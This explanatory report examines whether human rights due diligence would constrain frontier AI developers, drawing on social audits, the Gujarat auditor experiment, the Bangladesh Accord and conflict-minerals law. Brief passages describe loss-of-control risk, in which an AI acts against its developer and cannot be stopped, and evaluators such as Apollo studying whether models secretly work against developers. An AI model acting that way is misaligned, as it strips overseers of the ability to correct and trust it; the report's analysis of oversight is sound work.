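# Would human rights due diligence constrain frontier AI developers?

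## What is human rights due diligence, and what would count as a constraint?

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company identifies the harm it does to people's rights, prevents what it can, tracks whether its measures work and accounts for how it has dealt with the harm. It took its present form in June 2011, when the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, had developed them over six years as a special representative of the UN Secretary-General. The Principles do not bind companies by themselves, but France, Germany, Norway and the European Union have since written parts of them into law. A newer question is whether such a duty would change what the developers of the most capable AI models do.

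### The three pillars

The Guiding Principles begin with the duty of states, under existing international law, to protect people against abuse by companies. A state is not responsible for every abuse a company commits, but it breaches its obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress such abuse.

Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and should address any adverse impact they are involved in. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the United Nations' official guide to this pillar, defines an adverse impact as an action that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right. Failures to act also count. The responsibility applies to companies of every size and sector. It covers at least the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights and the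 core labour standards of the International Labour Organization, even where the local government ignores those rights. Doing good elsewhere does not offset a failure to respect human rights.

The remaining pillar is access to remedy. A remedy is anything that puts harm right, such as compensation, reinstatement, an apology or a guarantee against repetition. Under the Principles, courts and other public bodies are the foundation of the system, and complaint channels outside the courts, called grievance mechanisms, supplement them. Companies should run or join some of these channels.

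International treaties generally place no direct obligations on companies. McCorquodale and Nolan point out in *The Effectiveness of Human Rights Due Diligence* that the corporate responsibility to respect human rights therefore rests on social expectation and stays largely voluntary until a legislature gives it legal force.

### Six steps, followed through one retailer

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has turned the outline into a six-step method in its guidance for companies, which also covers bribery and the environment (OECD, 2018). An invented clothing retailer, based on examples that the OECD and the UN use, illustrates the steps. The retailer buys jackets from a factory abroad. Its buyers set a delivery date that they know from earlier orders the factory cannot meet in normal hours, and they restrict the factory's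 use of subcontractors.

The retailer starts by embedding responsible conduct in its policies and management. Its board adopts a policy, writes conditions into supplier contracts and gives named managers responsibility. The OECD wants particular attention paid to staff whose decisions raise or lower the risk, who here are the buyers who set delivery dates. Few companies seem to carry their policies through to purchasing. The OECD's *Responsible Business Outlook* (2026), a study of the 10,000 largest listed companies, found that 69% had made a public commitment on at least one issue of responsible conduct, but only 7% reported building their social supply-chain policy into their purchasing practices.

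The retailer next identifies harms. It scans its whole business for the countries, products and suppliers where harm is most likely and most serious, then examines those more closely. It maps subcontractors and talks to workers and unions. Suppose it finds that managers in its own shops turn away applicants from a racial minority, that workers at the jacket factory do excessive overtime, and that the factory has passed embroidery on to children who work at home, against the terms of its contract. The retailer must then establish how it is involved in each harm, because that determines what it must do about it, and must rank the harms if it cannot deal with all of them at once.

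The third step is to cease, prevent or mitigate the harm. The retailer changes its hiring, sets delivery dates the factory can meet, and agrees with the factory on a plan, with deadlines, to end the children's work. It considers dropping the factory only as a last resort, and even then has to weigh what would happen to the people who would lose their income.

The retailer then tracks the results by checking whether hours have fallen and whether the children have stopped working. It would learn little from counting training sessions. It asks the workers as well as the factory's managers.

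In the fifth step, the company publishes the risks it found, how it ranked them, what it did about them and the results. It also tells the affected workers what is relevant to them. In the OECD's study, 6% of companies disclosed the outcomes of their supplier monitoring. That figure measures reporting, and practice may be better, because fear of lawsuits and bad publicity can keep a company from disclosing work it has done.

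Last, the retailer provides remedy, or cooperates in providing it, where it has caused or contributed to harm. The aim is to put people back where they would have been without the harm. One company in ten in the same study commits to providing remedy to people its activities have harmed.

The steps are listed in order for convenience, but in practice companies carry out several at once, and the steps inform each other. The OECD warns companies against treating its list of practical actions as a checklist.

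### Cause, contribution and linkage

The UN and the OECD distinguish three ways for a company to be involved in harm. The retailer's three findings fall one into each.

| Involvement | The retailer's case | What it must do | Does it owe remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm: its own activity is enough to produce it | Its shops reject minority applicants | Stop, and prevent a repeat | Yes |
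| It contributes: it produces the harm together with others, or leads or helps another party to do so | Its delivery dates push the factory into excessive overtime | Stop its contribution, and use its influence to reduce what remains | Yes |
| It is directly linked: a business partner's harm is tied to its products, services or operations | Children embroider its jackets in breach of contract | Use its influence to get the partner to prevent or reduce the harm | No, though it may choose to |

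The distinction between contribution and linkage matters because a company that is only linked to a harm has no responsibility to provide remedy. The OECD gives three factors for telling them apart: how far the company encouraged the harm, how far it could or should have foreseen it, and whether it did anything to make it less likely. The contribution must also be substantial, so having a business relationship or creating general conditions in which harm is possible is not enough. All three factors suggest that the retailer contributed to the overtime, since it knew the timetable was unworkable and ordered anyway. Its position on the embroidery looks better, but if it learns about the children and places the same order on the same terms next season, it becomes harder to call it merely linked.

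A company can be directly linked to a harm even if it has no contract with whoever caused it. For example, a company whose product contains cobalt that children mined is directly linked to their labour, even if it bought the cobalt through a smelter and a trader.

When a company cannot address every impact at once, severity decides which comes first. Severity depends on how grave the impact is, how many people it affects, and how hard it is to undo. An impact can be severe on one of these grounds alone. Money helps undo a harm only so far as it restores people to where they were. The retailer can perhaps compensate a seamstress for excess hours, but it cannot give a child back a year of missed school. Ordinary risk management weighs an event's severity and likelihood together. For human rights, severity outranks likelihood, and the OECD accepts that a company may put a possible loss of life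 ahead of more probable but lesser harms. A company should stop any harm to which it contributes, wherever that harm ranks.

The influence in the table is called leverage, meaning a company's ability to change the wrongful conduct of another party. A retailer that buys most of a factory's output has much more leverage than one that buys 2%. The United Nations expects a company with little leverage to increase it by offering the supplier training or incentives, or by joining with other buyers. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship. It may stay for a time if the supplier provides something essential and no reasonable alternative exists, but it has to show continuing efforts to address the abuse and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences of staying. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change.

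### Whose risk, and how much effort

The phrase "due diligence" comes from commerce. Before a company buys another, its lawyers and accountants search the target's books for debts, lawsuits and doubtful assets that could cost the buyer money. Human rights due diligence continues after a deal closes and, more importantly, looks for risks to people rather than to the company. The jacket factory's overtime may cost the retailer nothing, or even save it money, so a financial check could properly pass over it. The UN allows companies to run both kinds of due diligence through one risk-management system, provided it covers risks to the people whose rights are at stake as well as material risks to the company.

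The UN's 2012 guide also contends that a business which endangers human rights increasingly endangers its own long-term interests. Companies' own assessments suggest that risks to people and risks to the business overlap only partly. The OECD examined reports by non-financial companies under EU sustainability standards and found that, on nine of ten topics, more companies reported a significant negative impact than a material financial risk. The gap was especially wide for workers in the value chain. Some of this may reflect difficulties of measurement. But a legal duty is valuable mainly where a company puts people at risk without a matching financial risk to itself, because where the two risks coincide, self-interest would lead the company to act anyway.

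The company must make an adequate effort. The UN guide uses a law dictionary's definition of due diligence, which is the prudence to expect of a reasonable person in the particular circumstances, with no absolute standard. Lawyers call this a duty of means, as opposed to a duty to guarantee a result. A retailer that sets workable delivery dates, checks on the factory and listens to its workers may have met the duty even if some of them still sew past midnight. A regulator has to judge whether those steps were adequate, which is harder than reading a time sheet and makes it easier for a company to satisfy the regulator with documented procedures alone.

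Legal scholars have argued over whether the Principles invite this confusion. In *The concept of 'due diligence' in the UN guiding principles*, McCorquodale and Bonnitcha held that the text uses the term both for a process of managing business risks and for a standard of conduct that discharges an obligation, without explaining how the two relate. Ruggie and Sherman (2017), in *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles: A Reply*, rejected this criticism and denied that due diligence is at the heart of the Principles. The text gives them some support, since a company that has caused harm should help to remedy it however good its process was, and due diligence does not automatically free it from legal liability. Still, McCorquodale and Nolan warn that in practice companies may falsely assume that running the process amounts to respecting rights. The result is usually called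 cosmetic compliance, meaning procedures that satisfy a rule on paper but leave conduct unchanged.

### From voluntary standard to law

The Principles recommended a mix of voluntary and mandatory measures, and several European countries adopted mandatory ones. France passed a duty of vigilance law in 2017, and the Netherlands passed a child labour law in 2019. In 2021, Germany passed a supply chain act and Norway a transparency act. The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) in 2024 and has since narrowed it. *Alignment within Reach* (OECD Watch, 2026) describes the directive as the first EU-wide requirement of its kind.

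The OECD counts 84% of its member countries as now having some regulation related to due diligence, though this generous count includes rules that only require reporting and rules on particular products. The OECD's *Mapping social and environmental due diligence legislation* compares 21 measures in 11 jurisdictions with the six steps and finds important differences as well as common ground. Some divergence is unavoidable. The OECD (2026) observes that turning a voluntary standard into a statute involves discretion, because legislators balance flexibility against legal certainty, and that their definition of a supply chain can affect where companies direct their efforts. A law based on the UN standard may cover much less than the standard itself, which applies to a company's whole value chain, including those who receive its products.

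### Frontier AI developers and four groups of harm

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and that others can build into many products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. The harms at issue fall into four groups, and a duty that reduces harms in one group may have no effect on those in another.

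One group of harms falls on the workers and communities who supply what goes into a model. The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights*, a guide from the UN's corporate responsibility initiative, describes data labelling, or tagging the examples models learn from, as often low-paid and insecure, particularly in poorer countries. It connects the mining of cobalt and lithium for electronics with armed conflict and child labour. Data centres also draw on local water and electricity, and data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. This group closely resembles the retailer's problem, including the long chain of suppliers.

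Users, who deal with the model directly, may lose privacy, receive false or biased answers, or be unable to learn how a system reached a decision about them. The developer's own product does these harms, so a finding that the developer caused or contributed to them is at least plausible.

Other people never use the model but are harmed by what a developer's customers do with it, as when an employer screens job applicants with a biased system, or a police force or an army uses AI to watch or target people. It is debatable whether the developer contributes to such harms or is only linked to them, and the United Nations guide has examples of both. In the guide, an internet company contributes to harm by handing user data to a government that then traces and prosecutes dissidents, while a company whose scanning products are used by clinics to screen for female foetuses is only linked to it. Like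 those products, a general-purpose model has many legitimate uses. If the comparison holds, the developer would have to use its leverage over the customer but would not owe the victims a remedy. The comparison would be weaker if the developer knew what a particular customer planned or worked to adapt the model to those plans.

The last group is large-scale harm from misuse or loss of control. Misuse includes using a model to help make a biological weapon or to attack a power grid. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. The UN Global Compact acknowledges that systems that can make independent decisions raise problems of safety and oversight, and that competition between AI companies may compromise safety, but it gives far more space to privacy, discrimination and work. Under the severity rule, such harm would seem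 to rank very high, since it could be grave, widespread and impossible to undo. The identification step fits less well, because its purpose, in the words of the United Nations, is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people", and nobody can name in advance the victims of a catastrophe that may never happen.

### Five tests

The Modern Slavery PEC's *Effectiveness of mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence* (2024), an evidence review from a British research centre, separates three things a due diligence law might achieve: compliance, a change in business behaviour, and less abuse. It found very little empirical evidence on whether the laws prevent, reduce or remedy abuse. Because a law can achieve compliance without the other two, we need five more specific tests to judge whether due diligence would constrain AI developers.

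1. Does the duty reach the company and the harm? A law confined to suppliers would cover the children who embroider the retailer's jackets and miss a customer whom a flammable jacket burns. For an AI developer, the same limit would take in data labellers and leave out everyone who suffers from the finished model.

2. Does the process detect the harm? An inspector who visits the factory at noon, by appointment, will not see the night shift or the embroiderers at home. A developer can likewise assess a model before release and miss a use that appears months later.

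3. Does it change a decision? A meaningful constraint is a duty that changes a decision the company would otherwise have made. The retailer moves its delivery date and loses part of the season. A developer might delay a release, turn down a contract with a security agency, or keep a safeguard that costs it customers. Writing down a decision already taken does not count. Companies seldom reveal what they would have done without the duty, so the evidence has to come from comparisons over time or between firms, from internal records, and from what courts and regulators force into the open.

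4. Does it deliver remedy? What matters is whether people received compensation, got their jobs back or saw the abuse stop. The number of complaints that a company logged and closed is a poor substitute.

5. Does breach cost anything? The cost may be a fine, damages, a court order or a lost contract, and its size matters only in relation to what the company gains by carrying on. A penalty that would alarm the jacket retailer might be a small item beside the revenue from a leading AI model.

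## Do audits find the abuses they are meant to find?

A company cannot prevent or remedy abuses it does not know about, and most companies that buy from distant factories rely on social audits to find them. A social audit is an inspection of a workplace against a labour or safety code, usually by a private firm that the supplier or the buyer pays. Audits often miss serious abuse, partly for practical reasons such as short visits and coached workers. But the best evidence suggests that the main reasons are who hires the auditor and what happens after a bad report.

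### How a social audit works

Suppose the jacket retailer wants its factory audited. It first chooses a code. One option is SA8000, a standard from the American non-profit Social Accountability International that factories can be certified to. Another is SMETA, the audit method of Sedex, a British membership organisation through which suppliers share one audit with several buyers. The retailer typically gives the factory a list of auditing firms it accepts. The factory picks one, agrees on a date or a window of a few weeks, and usually pays for the audit. Some buyers pay for audits themselves or send their own staff, and some auditors arrive unannounced.

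The auditors meet the managers, walk through the building, check licences, payroll and time records, interview workers, and go over their findings with the managers before they leave. For years, SMETA's guidance based the length of the visit on the size of the workforce. A factory with 101 to 500 workers got two auditor-days, which could mean two auditors for one day. In that time they were to interview 26 workers, 20 of them in groups, so the interviews took about six hours in total. The interviews normally take place at the factory, where supervisors can see who goes in.

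The audit report goes to whoever commissioned it and to any buyers the factory shares it with. Workers and their unions rarely see it. If the auditors find violations, the factory receives a list of corrections with deadlines, and an auditor later checks whether they were made, either on a second visit or from photographs and documents.

Everyone who handles an audit report has some reason to prefer one that finds no abuses. The factory could lose orders over a bad report, the auditing firm wants the factory's business next year, and the buyer needs the goods. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) describes managers who coached workers before interviews and kept a second set of books for inspectors.

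Audits also detect some abuses more easily than others. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, Mark Anner (2012) examined 805 factory audits conducted from 2002 to 2010 by the Fair Labor Association, an American monitoring body. He found that its programme emphasised wages, hours and physical safety much more than workers' rights to organise and strike. Threats against union members are harder for an auditor to detect than missing fire extinguishers because they leave little written evidence.

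### Ali Enterprises, Rana Plaza and Brumadinho

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a Karachi garment factory whose main customer was the German discount chain KiK. Bars covered the windows, and many workers could not get through the exits. About three weeks earlier the factory had obtained an SA8000 certificate, which covers health and safety. The Italian certification company RINA had issued it after a Pakistani subcontractor inspected the site, as Declan Walsh and Steven Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned*.

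A Karachi court convicted two men in 2020 of setting the fire as part of an extortion scheme, and KiK has stressed that no auditor could have foreseen arson. That is a fair point about how the fire began, but it doesn't explain why so few people got out. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, built a computer simulation of the fire for the victims' lawyers and concluded in 2018 that fairly simple safety measures would have saved many lives. The building had blocked exits, which safety inspections are meant to find.

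The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed 1,134 people. It held five garment factories, and auditors had examined at least two of them against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme run by European retailers. The German company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the two, Phantom Apparel, less than a year before the collapse. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a Berlin legal organisation that brought a complaint over the audit, says the audit report described the building's construction as good. TÜV Rheinland replied that a social audit is not a structural survey.

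TÜV Rheinland was largely right about the scope of the audit. The scheme relied on local authorities to certify buildings and did not send engineers. But the owner had added storeys without proper permission, and heavy generators stood on the upper floors. When cracks appeared on 23 April, a local engineer looked at them and declared the building unsafe. Managers ordered the workers back in the next morning. One visit by an engineer was enough to find the danger, but the audits had never required one, so a buyer who took "audited" to mean "safe" was relying on an inspection that had not been made.

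On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste for the company Vale burst at Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German firm separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable twice in 2018. This was an engineering inspection rather than a social audit, and the inspectors had the expertise and the relevant measurement. They calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, in which waste suddenly behaves like a fluid. At 1.0 a slope is about to fail, and experts whom Vale had consulted recommended at least 1.3. Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais published messages in which a TÜV SÜD engineer complained that Vale would press his team to sign. They also allege that Vale had replaced another engineering firm that refused to sign.

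TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and says its declarations followed Brazilian rules. In 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. The case moved to the federal courts in 2023, and a federal judge scheduled hearings from February 2026 into 2027. In Germany, relatives of the dead filed a criminal complaint in Munich in 2019. The Munich regional court opened hearings on a civil claim in September 2021, and more than a thousand other claimants followed. In 2025, more than six years after the collapse, neither country's courts had reached a final decision on whether TÜV SÜD was liable.

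### Evidence from thousands of audits

Disasters are a skewed sample of audits, since an audit that gets a fire door unlocked doesn't make the news. Researchers have therefore studied auditing firms' records.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one large firm conducted in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, and when the supplier paid for the audit. The data record only what auditors wrote down, so they cannot show how many violations any team missed. But the makeup of an audit team does not change conditions in the factory. Unless the firm sent certain teams to better factories in ways the statistical controls missed, the number of violations reported depends partly on who conducts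 the audit.

Familiarity with a factory seems to make auditors less alert or more forgiving on repeat visits. Factories may instead be fixing problems between visits, but the study compared repeat visits by the same auditor with repeat visits by new ones, which makes that explanation less likely. Buyers can rotate auditors, train them better and mix the teams at little cost. Paying for the audits themselves would cost buyers more, which may be why so many suppliers still pay for them.

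Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour scholar at Cornell University, studied more than 40,000 audits from 2011 to 2017 for his book *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021). In about 45% of the audits, the auditing firm's staff judged the records they were shown to be false or unreliable. Kuruvilla also found no general improvement in compliance over the seven years.

If almost half the audits rest on doubtful records, a flat trend in reported violations could hide some real improvement or decline. The 45% is the auditors' own estimate, and it leaves out any forgeries they failed to detect. These figures show that a factory's audit history doesn't give a buyer a dependable picture of its conditions.

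Locke, Qin and Brause (2007) came to a similar view of progress in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, an earlier study of Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. They concluded that monitoring alone had produced limited results, and that conditions improved considerably more where Nike also helped suppliers schedule their work better and raise quality. At the jacket factory, the same approach would mean looking at why it runs late as well as recording that it does.

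### The Gujarat experiment

None of these studies could compare auditors' reports with actual conditions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, did so for pollution rather than labour conditions, in the Indian state of Gujarat. It is probably the best evidence available on why auditors misreport.

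Gujarat already required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, as most factories do with social audits, and the auditor's report went to the state's pollution regulator. The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years. The other 240 stayed under the existing one.

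Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Engineers from independent technical colleges then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' readings at the same stacks and pipes. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

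The engineers also measured pollution at the ordinary plants, which were still audited under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, which honest measurement would be unlikely to produce.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
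|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 80% lower, or roughly 6% |
| Plants' actual emissions | Baseline for comparison | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

The experiment changed emissions as well as audit reports. Plants polluted less once they expected the regulator to receive honest readings, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and usually did so only for extreme violations.

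Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants where they answered to the central fund than at those where they answered to the plant. This makes it hard to blame a few dishonest auditors and suggests that ethics training would have achieved little.

The experiment has limits as a guide to social audits. It tested several changes together, so its results can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the fee or the repeat measurements. An engineer can also measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, but a second interviewer can't re-measure intimidation in the same way. A second visit can check wages, hours and exits if the first did not tip off the managers. Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment in 2015.

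More inspections alone did much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports a companion experiment in which the regulator roughly doubled its own inspections at randomly chosen plants, but average emissions hardly changed. The extra inspections mostly found moderate violations that the regulator did not consider worth a heavy penalty. A law that only required more audits could fail in the same way.

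### What the Bangladesh Accord did differently

Three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, two global union federations and a group of mainly European clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It eventually had more than 200 company signatories and covered about 1,600 factories. The Accord dealt only with fire, electrical and structural safety, and it differed from an ordinary social audit in almost every way.

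The brands paid for the inspections through annual fees that rose with the amount they bought, up to $500,000. A chief inspector whom the brands could not overrule ran the programme, and qualified engineers carried out the inspections. The Accord published each factory's report on its website, showing which repairs were due and whether the factory had made them. A factory that refused to make repairs lost its orders from every signatory brand. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work, which might mean offering higher prices, loans or a promise of continued orders.

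The contract bound the brands as well. The unions could take a brand to arbitration and enforce the award in court, which no audit code lets them do. They brought two cases in 2016, and both were settled. In the larger settlement, a brand whose name remains confidential agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it to repair factories.

By October 2014 the Accord's engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. Every factory had some, and many had been supplying audit-conscious brands for years. By the time the first agreement expired in 2018, factories had corrected about 85% of the hazards found in the original inspections. More than a hundred suppliers eventually lost access to the signatories' orders.

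A parallel scheme makes it harder to credit the binding contract for these results. North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable right to take a brand to arbitration. It covered fewer factories, and by the end of 2018 it reported that they had completed 93% of their repairs. The Alliance also used engineers, published its findings and cut off factories that refused to cooperate. Competition between the two schemes and the pressure that followed more than a thousand deaths probably helped both. The stronger argument for the binding contract is therefore that it kept brands paying after public attention moved on, rather than that it found more hazards. This is still a judgement, because neither scheme had a control group.

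Both schemes covered only the factories that members declared, but much subcontracted work took place elsewhere, as the retailer's embroidery illustrates. In *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg* (2015), Sarah Labowitz and Dorothée Baumann-Pauly counted more than 7,000 garment workplaces in Bangladesh, several times the number either scheme inspected.

Engineers visit a few times a year, while workers are in the building every day. Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many of these committees barely functioned. Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, tested what happens when buyers insist that factories follow this law. Her paper *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) describes an experiment with the Alliance's member companies in which she randomly assigned about half of 84 supplier factories to an enforcement programme.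 The Alliance trained the committees in those factories, required them to meet and inspect the factory, and followed up over several months.

The committees in those factories complied better with the law and carried out more of their duties, and safety indicators improved slightly. Boudreau found no loss of wages, employment or productivity. The gains came mainly from factories that were already better managed. A buyer that can end the relationship can get a committee working, but it can't easily supply managers competent enough to act on what the committee finds.

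### When an audit is worth having

The strongest evidence is that an audit is more likely to be truthful if the company under inspection neither picks nor pays the auditor, and if somebody else re-examines a sample of the work. A randomised experiment in Gujarat supports this, and Short and her co-authors found the same pattern in labour audits when they looked at who paid the auditor. Lawmakers have not always followed this evidence. The EU, for example, requires large online platforms to hire and pay the auditors who review them each year.

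An audit's scope matters just as much, though the evidence for this comes from cases rather than experiments. Even honest auditors could not have found the structural danger at Rana Plaza, because their audits did not cover the building's structure. People with an interest in finding the harm should help decide what auditors examine, as the unions did under the Accord.

An accurate report also has to reach someone who will act on it. In Gujarat, reports went to a regulator that could close plants, and in Bangladesh they went to buyers who had agreed in advance to withdraw their orders. Publishing a report lets workers and outside engineers spot what the auditor got wrong. Researchers have not isolated the effect of publication, and of these conditions, it has the least evidence behind it.

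Frontier AI developers began to admit outside evaluators on new terms in late 2026, and the best feature of those terms appears to be that the evaluators charge no fee. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, took no payment for an eleven-week assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). About two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews, far more attention than a garment factory gets. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which the research group works unpaid and OpenAI covers the computing costs. But each developer chose its own evaluators, and OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff, so even unpaid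 evaluators need the company's goodwill to be let back in.

OpenAI has kept a good deal of control over the scope of its independent assessments. It decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond what the two agreed. Apollo Research, which is studying whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers, can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its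 Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Anthropic went further on access, describing METR's as "employee-like" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Both developers can redact what evaluators publish. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The evaluators' right to disclose such limits is an advantage over the ordinary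 social audit, whose readers seldom learn what the auditor could not see. But it does not let anyone repeat the measurements, and repeating them is what kept auditors honest in Gujarat. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full METR report. On 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined, saying that the missing material could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

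## Did due diligence on conflict minerals reduce harm?

In July 2010, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Section 1502 made supply-chain due diligence a legal duty for minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo. This was seven years before France's vigilance law, so researchers have had time to measure its effects. They have found no sign that it made eastern Congo more peaceful. Violence probably rose around gold mines, and the evidence on the other minerals is mixed.

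### What the American and European laws require

Section 1502 covers gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten (the last three are known as the "3T" minerals). Armed groups in eastern Congo finance themselves partly by controlling or taxing the mines. Congress hoped that these groups would lose income, and have more reason to stop fighting, if American companies had to find out where their metals came from. The law requires a company to investigate and publish what it learns, but does not forbid it to buy from a mine that a militia controls.

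The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US-listed companies, wrote the detailed rule in 2012. A company first works out whether any of the four minerals is necessary to a product it makes or pays others to make. If so, it conducts a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by sending its suppliers a standard questionnaire. If the minerals may have come from Congo or its nine neighbours, and not from scrap, the company must trace them further and try to find out whether they benefited armed groups. For this, nearly all companies use the OECD's minerals guidance, which calls for independent audits of smelters. The company files a public report every year.

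The EU passed its Conflict Minerals Regulation in 2017 and applied it from January 2021. It covers the same minerals but places the duty on different companies.

| | Section 1502 | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Listed companies whose products need the minerals | Importers of the ores and metals, above set yearly volumes |
| Which origins matter | Congo and its nine neighbours | Conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere |
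| Are finished goods covered? | Yes | No |
| Who enforces it | The SEC | National authorities |

A European company that imports finished servers therefore has no duty under the EU regulation, however much tantalum they contain.

A court ruling and advice from SEC staff soon weakened the American rule. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that the rule violated companies' freedom of speech by making them declare that their products had not been found "DRC conflict free". SEC staff then told companies that they needed an independent audit of their due diligence only if they chose to call a product conflict free. In 2017, the staff added that they would not recommend action against companies that left out the description of their due diligence. The House of Representatives voted 233 to 186 that year to repeal the section, according to CSIS's *Dodd-Frank 1502 and the Congo Crisis*, but the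 repeal never became law. The staff advice does not bind the SEC's commissioners, but some companies took it to mean that nobody would face a penalty, according to *Conflict Minerals* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

### Smelters, tags and the missing origins

Researchers have mapped about 2,800 small mines in eastern Congo. Many are remote and dangerous to visit, and an electronics company may have a thousand suppliers between itself and any one mine. Relatively few smelters process the ore, and they are the last place where anyone can check its origin, because ore from different mines mixes when it melts. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, runs the leading programme of smelter audits, and buyers check the smelters their suppliers name against its approved list.

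The smelters in turn depend on tagging schemes. The best known is ITSCI, which the tin and tantalum industries set up. Inspectors first approve a mine as free of armed groups. An official then attaches a numbered tag to each bag of ore, and paperwork travels with the bag through traders to the exporter and the smelter. The tag is useful only if the official knew where the ore came from.

Even when everyone cooperates, little of this information reaches the company that has to report. Smelters treat their sources as a trade secret, so some audit programmes tell buyers only whether a smelter sources from high-risk countries, or publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. GAO reviewed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023 and estimated that 94% of the companies had carried out due diligence, and that 62% of those could not determine whether their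 minerals came from the region. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report for the previous year put that figure at 53%, though samples of this size are too small to establish a trend. Only 15% could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not. Seven of the 1,017 companies submitted an independent audit.

A company that searches properly and reports that it does not know has complied with the rule, so widespread ignorance after ten years of reports is not evidence of widespread lawbreaking.

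### What happened to the violence

The law changed the minerals trade well before companies filed the first reports in 2014. In September 2010, Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces for six months. In 2011, two coalitions of electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their ore had no connection to the conflict. Few smelters could prove this at the time, so the policy was close to a boycott.

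*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) used the locations of mines and violent events from 2004 to 2012 to compare areas under the ban with other parts of eastern Congo, before and after the Act. It found that looting and violence against civilians increased. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, summarizes the study in *Dodd-Frank's Conflict-Minerals Rule Increases Violence in the Congo* and gives the increases as 143% for violence and 291% for looting. These are short-run estimates for the affected areas, not the whole country as the summary's title implies. Parker and Vadheim explain the increases using the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit": a militia that taxes the same miners every month has some interest in keeping them alive and at work, but it has more to gain from robbing them once their ore stops selling.

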